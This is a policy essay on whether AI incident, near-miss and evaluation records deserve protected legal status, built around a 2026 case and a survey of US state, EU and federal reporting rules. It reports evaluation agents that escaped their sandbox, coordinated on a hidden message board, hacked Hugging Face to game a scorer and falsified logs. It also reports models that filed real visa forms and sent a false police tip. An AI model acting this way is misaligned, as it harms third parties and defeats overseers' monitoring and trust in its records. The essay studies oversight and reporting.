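# Should AI incident and evaluation records be treated as critical national data?

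## What the records contain and what a protected status would decide

AI developers keep records of how their systems behave in testing and in use. Some are incident records, which show what a system did when it caused harm or broke its limits, along with any later analysis of the cause. Others show what a system can do, or what weaknesses people found when they tried to make it misbehave. Most of these records stay with the companies that produced them. It is an open question whether the law should give them their own status, and what that status should involve. Possible models include the rules for information about critical infrastructure (the systems whose loss would seriously damage a country's security, economy or public health) and the confidential reporting schemes used in aviation and medicine. A case from the summer of 2026 produced nearly every kind of record in dispute.

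### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well some of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, meaning they could take actions on a computer as well as produce text. OpenAI had intended to seal the test environment off from the internet, but the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The damage was modest. Hugging Face found that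 the agents had reached five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had entered its production infrastructure. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert inside OpenAI on 19 July started a separate investigation. On 20 July the two companies shared their findings and realized that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July.

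The rest came out in instalments. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline that ran to 23 printed pages (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. On 5 August, OpenAI staff described the message board at Black Hat, a security conference. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR released a 91-page analysis written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report still left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

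The August documents also showed what OpenAI's own staff had seen before the break-in. One internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline and fixed the problems they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of detection and response had not understood what the message board meant. OpenAI therefore had records of a developing problem for about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who could have acted on the combined records did not have them all.

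After the break-in, the evidence was in at least three places. Hugging Face had its platform logs and had recovered some of the agents' own logs from a third party's machine that the agents had used as a staging post. By matching the two sets of logs, it reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to its timeline, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had the transcripts, which show each agent's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") alongside its actions.

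Hugging Face and OpenAI both first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. After studying some 1,300 transcripts, METR's researchers concluded that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already found a way to produce the required answers. Most of them went after Hugging Face because they hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked, which they expected to disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Someone trying to prevent a similar attack would want to know the agents' motive, and could hardly have worked it out from Hugging Face's logs.

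METR got its access by agreement with OpenAI, and the terms affect how far its findings can be relied on. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted computing credits that they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the earlier events in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, objected that the set was incomplete, and received a much broader one on a third visit. Its researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and METR deserves credit for disclosing that this affected some of their choices in drafting.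 They stand by their conclusions, but their dependence on OpenAI's goodwill put them in an awkward position.

### Control incidents and near misses

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary US guide, contains definitions that fit the case closely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in October 2026. The guide uses the current administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

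In this guide, a control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or secure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so if an agent follows instructions that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. A control incident may occur in development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

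A control incident is one in which the AI system is the source, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one in which a computer system or its information is the target. July's events were both, a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without a cybersecurity incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic, another leading developer, was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. It hacked nothing, and the department processed none of the applications, but the model had left the task its operator set.

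Under these definitions, OpenAI's trouble began well before 11 July. Agents gained administrator rights over an internal service on 26 June, which was already a control incident, although it had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. An episode on 8 May looks like a near miss. An agent that could not finish its task without internet access tried to get around the block and failed. That classification is debatable, since the definition depends on whether an action "compromises" a control and on how "significant" is interpreted. The agencies have left how to score severity to future work.

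The definitions are also narrower than ordinary usage. Under them, a user who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions has not caused a control incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunction among the incidents that need managing. A legal status tied only to control incidents would miss all records of that sort.

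### The kinds of record

Raw logs are the earliest records. Software writes them automatically, at the developer and at any other company whose machines the agents touch. With enough of them, a reader can establish what happened and in what order, and if they include the chain of thought, some of the reasons why. They are hard to read and not fully reliable. METR estimated that the agents had deliberately falsified entries in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, though as far as METR could tell these were all small experiments. Most transcripts were also missing some activity. There was so much material that METR had to give much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR listed this as a limitation and could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it.

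An incident report is a human-written summary, usually produced within days by the company that caused the event or the one that suffered it. Readers learn that something happened, whom it affected and what they should do now. Hugging Face, for example, advised its users to replace their access tokens. Writing so quickly makes reports less accurate, as the early accounts of the agents' motive showed.

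Near-miss reports describe events that could foreseeably have become incidents. The developer's own staff usually must write them, because there is no victim to notice the event. Hoefer argues for collecting them because a series of close calls can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. They are also the easiest records to leave unwritten. The public learned of OpenAI's May episode only because a serious incident later led investigators to review the logs.

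A root-cause analysis explains why an event occurred and what would have prevented it. The developer can write one, or outside investigators can if the developer gives them access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the trouble to tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its chain-of-thought monitoring system, which it had not switched on for these evaluations, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Other developers can use findings like these directly, and so can opposing lawyers in a lawsuit.

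Red-team findings are weaknesses discovered by deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Employees, contractors, outside researchers and other AI models produce them, and the three agencies advise developers to test their control measures this way before relying on them. A finding normally includes enough detail to reproduce the failure, which can help a developer fix the system but can also help an attacker exploit it. The previously unknown software flaws that the agents used posed the same problem, and OpenAI reported them privately to the software's maker so that it could fix them.

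Finally, evaluation results are the outcomes of structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. Developers produce most of them, and independent evaluators and government institutes produce some. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Both figures would be accurate, but either would mislead a reader who did not know the set-up. An evaluation result therefore has to include which safeguards were on, how much computation the model could use, and whether it could have cheated.

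### What "protected" could mean

"Critical national data" is not a settled legal term for any of these records. US law has related terms. The government designates critical infrastructure, and a 2002 law protects information about it that companies voluntarily give the government. Neither term was created for AI test transcripts, and no established rule sets out what would follow if a government declared an AI developer's logs to be critical national data. The phrase could support a minister's case for keeping the logs secret or a campaigner's demand to make them public.

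The word "protected" has the same problem. It can mean protected from loss or protected from view, and a statute that merely called a file "protected" would not settle which was meant. A company can do either or both to the same file, and the Hugging Face case includes an example of each. When OpenAI took its compromised internal service offline on 5 July, it preserved the service's storage, which protected the agents' messages from loss when the rebuild wiped them from the live system. Seven weeks later, OpenAI kept other records from public view. METR's private report to the company had quoted more than 100 passages of raw agent reasoning, but OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed thirty in the published version. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information, though METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise,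 nothing important to its conclusions had been removed.

It helps, then, to break the status into six separate choices:

1. Must the developer make the record and keep it?
2. Must the developer report it to anyone?
3. Who holds it?
4. Who may read it?
5. May a court or a regulator use it against the company?
6. When, if ever, does it become public?

Everything else depends on the duty to make and keep records. The transcripts that METR read lacked timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so METR had to estimate them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. A duty to report goes further, and existing laws set different thresholds for it. GovAI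 notes that OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the break-in, while California officials said that it fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Holding a record is different from being allowed to read it. METR's researchers read transcripts in OpenAI's offices, while OpenAI decided which transcripts to supply and how much of them the public would see. A government agency could hold records that almost nobody may read, and a company could keep its own records but be required to open them to any qualified researcher who asks.

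The possibility that records will be used in court discourages candour. As Hoefer points out, a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Companies plan for this. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike, the security firm that checked its findings, as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. In the US, such an arrangement can support a claim of privilege, the rule that keeps a document from being demanded or used as evidence, although the report mentions no such claim. A legislature could remove the worry with a safe harbour, a promise that people who report in good faith will face reduced or no punishment for what they reveal. It would then have to explain to injured parties why they are not allowed to use that evidence.

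The decisions about publication are mostly about when to publish and how much detail to include. Hugging Face warned its users within days, before it knew who had attacked it. The fuller explanation came in late August, after OpenAI had reported the flaws in the internal service to its maker and worked with that company on the repairs. Publishing everything on 16 July would have spread errors and might have given attackers a method. If Hugging Face had published nothing, OpenAI would not have had the notice that prompted its first call, and the public would have had no reason to ask about the incident.

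Four positions on the status of these records answer the six questions differently. People who see the records as a national security asset would require developers to make and keep them and to report them promptly to a security agency. The agency would hold the records, show them to cleared officials and selected defenders, control their use in court, and publish only what could not help an adversary. Advocates of confidential safety reporting would have developers keep full records and report them, including near misses, to a body with no power to punish. That body would hold the reports, let only its own analysts read them, keep them out of lawsuits and enforcement, and publish the lessons with names removed. Supporters of a public record would legally require developers to make and keep the records and report them to a public authority. The authority would hold them in a register that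 anyone could read and any court could use, and would publish each entry promptly, leaving out details that an attacker could exploit. Defenders of company property would let developers decide which records to make, keep and report beyond what the law already requires. Developers would hold the records themselves, grant access by contract, give them to courts only under the ordinary rules of evidence and trade secrecy, and publish when they choose.

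## What the law now requires of these records

No government has yet given AI incident and evaluation records a legal status of their own. Developers face two US state laws, the European Union's AI Act, and unenforceable US federal requests. General laws on securities and data breaches also cover some incidents.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

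A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the Act defines as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its responses) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
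- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Of the four reportable events, only deception of the developer can qualify before anyone has been harmed.

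The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach logs or transcripts, or explain the cause. Members of the public can also file reports, which the office may review but is not required to.

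Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries may turn out to be more informative, since no other part of the Act gives officials a regular view of models the company has not released. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

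The public may not read either kind of document. The Act exempts both, along with certain whistleblower reports, from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law. The California Legislature justified this in its findings by saying that the documents could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the attorney general may still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information. Few companies train models of this size, so a detailed summary could easily identify the company concerned, and leaving out enough detail to prevent this may make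 the report of little use to other developers.

SB 53's exemption from public records requests is much weaker than a privilege, because nothing in the Act prevents a court from ordering a developer to produce its copy of a report. The Act also contains no safe harbour for a company that reports promptly and candidly. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the Act states no fine if they don't.

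The Act does little to preserve records. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company that never writes down a troubling episode, or deletes the logs before anyone asks for them, breaks no record-keeping rule in the Act.

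California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, and the Act's text supports that reading. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the deception provision applied. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models circumvented controls intended to isolate them while running with reduced safeguards. ExploitGym measured hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer may not have applied. Even so, the state would have had to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, and that this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act gives no measure of "materially increased".

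On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models with the attack. If the incident had qualified, the deadline would therefore have been 4 August, two weeks after the company publicly acknowledged the models' role. By then, the four required items would have added little to what was already on OpenAI's website.

### New York

From 1 January 2027, New York will apply almost the same definitions as California, but with a much shorter deadline. The New York State Legislature's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act, gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life is the same in both states.

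The reporting period also starts at different points in the two states. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, so a company cannot delay its report by putting off its conclusion. That wording would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff traced an alert to the test run two weeks before the break-in but didn't understand what they had found. Lawyers could argue over whether the company had "learned" facts that were split among separate teams.

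Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the office opened an online portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by 1 January. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to register by filing a disclosure statement with the company's names, addresses, principal owners and three contacts, and to renew it at least every two years. The statement gives the office people to call in an emergency, but no incident or test data. Large developers also pay proportionate shares of the office's running costs.

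Like California, New York requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, and the public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports under the freedom of information law. In New York, a report stays exempt when the office passes it to another government body. The first yearly summary is due in 2028 and may include recommended changes to the law.

A company deciding how frankly to write its report will notice that the office must consider sending it to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations of it, but Bot Mutiny points out that the Act does not address suits under other laws. An injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and ask for the company's internal records.

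Both states allow for a future federal system by letting their offices designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting standards. A developer that meets those standards then counts as complying with the state's reporting rule. New York requires developers to send it a copy of any report they send to federal authorities, at the same time. California has no such condition, so its emergency office might stop receiving reports if the state designated a federal standard.

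New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July 2026. Its reporting triggers match California's, so if the Hugging Face break-in were repeated in 2027, it would probably not be reportable in New York either.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate reporting duties for AI systems in high-risk uses and for the most capable general-purpose models. Both depend on the term "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One of these harms must therefore have occurred, but it can be far smaller than California requires, since a single death is enough.

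High-risk systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants and those that lenders use to assess borrowers. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Neither US state has a comparable rule on preserving evidence.

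These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The July break-in happened before even the original date, and a hacking benchmark would not fit neatly into the high-risk category anyway.

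The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two US states. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

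A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and OpenAI signed, sets the deadlines. Signatories promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. They also promise to send updates, submit a final report after resolving the incident, and keep the documents for five years. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report on its risks, with evaluation results and samples of the model's inputs and outputs. No other regime covered here requires or invites developers to hand over so much detail about how a test went.

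Very little of this automatically reaches the public. Article 78 requires the authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, and in particular to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and security interests. The EU's general law on access to documents still applies, but it lets the Commission refuse a request to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Confidentiality does not stop the Commission from using what it learns to enforce the Act. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in.

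OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face case. The Act itself may not have required this, because five datasets of customer content may not amount to serious harm to property, and because the Act's duties cover models on the EU market, which some test versions never reach. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better and would have given OpenAI until about 25 July. Notification does not automatically lead to an inquiry. GovAI observes that the EU does not require an independent external investigation, or require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. METR's inquiry took place because OpenAI agreed to it.

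### US federal policy

Under federal law, a developer that finds alarming behaviour in its own tests may not have to tell anyone. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe a patchwork of general laws that apply only if the incident has some further consequence. None of these laws concerns the model's behaviour itself. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

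A broader cybersecurity law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require organisations in critical infrastructure sectors to report major cyber incidents that they suffer. Congress passed it in 2022, but the reporting duties depend on detailed rules that are not yet in force. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) found in late September that key details were still uncertain. The law would produce reports from some victims of AI agents, but it would not generally require the developer whose agents did the damage to report their behaviour.

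#### The Key Practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the NIST, NSA and CISA guide that defined control incidents, is the most detailed federal statement on how to handle these records, and it is voluntary. One of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guide calls on developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. It also creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

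In principle, the guide would fix much of what went wrong with the records in July, including the missing timestamps. The agencies "strongly encourage" adoption (NSA, 2026), but the guide sets no penalty for developers that ignore it. Developers that follow it get no promise about how the government or a court might later use their after-action reports. The technical groundwork is also incomplete. NIST's November bulletin, which drew on a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work.

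#### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House has been blunter. Hoefer reports that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded to Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms by telling developers to report incidents and repair any damage immediately. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders as warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". They did not name a statute requiring notification, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

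That meeting did put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of building a system through which developers will warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The system covers more than the Key Practices, which concentrate on agents that exceed their operators' limits. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days from the meeting, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Because an intelligence chief leads the task force and a defence official is designing the system, the reports could end up in the security agencies, but the task force has yet to settle who will hold them, who may read them, or whether they will be exempt from disclosure.

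Reporting deadlines also have a practical limit, because developers can only report what they notice. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that the company detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done. The company would probably have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, and the police would have been no better off. Rules on logging and monitoring may therefore do more for prompt notice than a shorter deadline would.

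#### The accord and the testing framework

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, who has called it "morally binding". Stan reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors could regularly read records that few outsiders have seen until now. Their access will depend largely on their contracts, as METR's did.

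Under a separate voluntary framework that a June 2026 executive order called for, the government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It can run its own tests and so hold evaluation results that the developer did not select. The public cannot judge what those tests cover because the administration has refused to release information about the framework. The withheld documents are now the subject of a lawsuit.

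#### Bills before Congress

Congress could replace these requests with duties. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would reach many near misses if it covered failed attempts. A Senate proposal would instead impose a duty of care on AI companies and empower the Secretary of Commerce to seek evidence that they were taking precautions. Developers would then have a reason to create and keep records even when nothing had gone wrong, because they might need them to prove their diligence.

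Congress could also preempt (override) state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress did this without creating a federal reporting duty, nothing would replace SB 53's reporting requirements. OpenAI has asked for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability, which would spare companies from filing with several authorities under different definitions. Harmonisation could produce more information or less, depending on which definition lawmakers choose.

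### The regimes compared

The table applies the six questions from the previous section to each regime. The EU column covers the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, because those rules come closest to the Hugging Face case.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | US federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the developer make and keep records?** | No duty to keep logs; unredacted content of published documents for five years | As in California | Must document serious incidents; Code signatories keep the documents for five years | Voluntary: retain evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs |
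| **Must it report?** | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No general duty; the task force demands immediate notice |
| **Who holds the records?** | Developer; emergency office holds short reports and summaries | Developer; financial regulator's office holds short reports and summaries | Developer; AI Office holds incident and model reports | Developer; agencies hold what companies share and their own test results |
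| **Who may read them?** | State officials, and other authorities on referral | State officials, and other authorities on referral | Officials bound by confidentiality | Not settled for the new channel |
| **Can they be used against the company?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; the guide offers no safe harbour |
| **When do they become public?** | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No routine publication of incident reports | When the developer chooses, unless another law applies |
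| **The Hugging Face case** | Below the threshold, according to officials | Not yet in force; same triggers as California | OpenAI notified authorities | A control incident, with no general duty to report it |

No regime in the table matches any of the four positions. California and New York keep reports from the public, as advocates of confidential safety reporting would want. But the authorities that receive the reports can share them with an enforcer, which those advocates would consider a serious mistake. The EU does much the same and collects more. Under all of these regimes, the developer keeps the full logs unless an authority uses some other power to demand them.

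### What the rules leave out

Near misses are the largest omission. Neither state law requires developers to report them, and the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Only the voluntary federal guide currently provides a channel for reporting near misses. On 8 May, for example, an OpenAI agent tried to get around its internet block and failed. If OpenAI had noticed at the time, it could have kept the attempt to itself without breaching any of the reporting rules described here. The same is probably true of the agents' takeover of an internal service on 26 June, which was already a control incident. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. People learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and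 the developers' own announcements, which strengthens GovAI's case.

California's whistleblower rules could bring a few of these episodes to light. If an employee is responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, and an engineer who has watched an agent fail to get through a firewall would struggle to meet that standard.

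Full evaluation results are also missing from public view. The two states require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An accurate summary can still omit the test conditions a reader needs to interpret a score, and a company that never releases the model does not have to publish a summary. The EU's AI Office can see considerably more, but it has to keep trade secrets confidential, and outside researchers have no general right to see the results.

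Red-team findings get even less attention. The EU requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Under the state laws, large developers must describe how they assess risks but need not list the weaknesses they find. None of these laws requires a developer to tell its competitors about a flaw that their models may share. If one company learns that its agents can build a hidden message board, the others may find out only when it decides to publish, or when their own agents build one.

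## The case for guarding the records as a national security asset

A detailed account of how one company's agents built a hidden message board would help other developers look for one in their own systems, but it would also help anyone who wanted to cause the same failure. People who see AI records as a national security asset worry mainly about the second use. A red-team finding can give an attacker a method, an evaluation result shows which models are most worth stealing, and a root-cause analysis reveals which alerts a company's staff tend to ignore.

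Because only a few companies build the most capable models, one company's records may also expose weaknesses in the others' models. A trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may well work on a competitor's. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the US non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that these companies train on much of the same data, and that a flaw in one model can spread to the systems built on it.

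Supporters also argue that only a government can combine these records with intelligence. A developer knows what happened on its own machines, but not whether a foreign intelligence service has been trying the same technique elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that a company's protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, collects reports for a similar reason. It revised its incident form in November 2026 to help it link events that would otherwise look unrelated (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

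The Hugging Face case supports this argument only if companies report early. The two companies matched their evidence the day after OpenAI's internal alert, so an agency that received both reports could have saved them little time. If OpenAI had also reported the message-board activity its staff saw in May, or the alert they traced in June, the agency would have had a suspect as soon as Hugging Face came forward. It might have warned OpenAI beforehand that its scattered alerts were connected. The benefit would come mostly from reports of the near misses and minor control incidents that current law does not cover.

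### A mandatory regime for security threats

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sets out what compulsory reporting might look like. He calls a sector "security-critical" if its worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands of people within months. He puts nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens in this group, and argues that frontier AI belongs there too. He bases his proposed rules on the US regimes for the other three sectors.

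Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with test results to support each claim. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in it. If the developer had claimed its model could not help a novice attack the electricity grid, and then found someone using it to do so, it would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate any emergency response. It could then demand logs and access to the model to find the cause, and order every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

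This definition includes near misses, as Ortega intends. His example is a nuclear plant that had to report an eight-hour fault in its secondary containment in 2024, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down. The definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event can't weaken a claim they haven't made. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, and companies would probably dispute where to set that threshold.

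The proposal covers models only after public release, so as drafted it would probably have missed July's break-in, which began in an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write security cases for internal use as well. The agency he proposes would have the power to obtain almost any record, but he sets no rule on confidentiality, so a legislature would still have to decide who else could see it.

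### How the US designates critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a different route to federal involvement, in which the president would designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include model developers, data centres, chip manufacturing and the platforms that deliver AI services. Its report describes threats that the group considers specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and the theft of model weights, as well as physical attacks. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

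Under a 2001 law, a system counts as critical infrastructure only if losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on the country. The government groups these systems into 16 sectors, such as energy and information technology. The Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the list and recommends changes, and the president decides. The last full revision was a 2024 memorandum known as NSM-22. CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector:

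- its assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society
- disrupting it would do debilitating harm
- existing rules do not adequately manage its risks
- it would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

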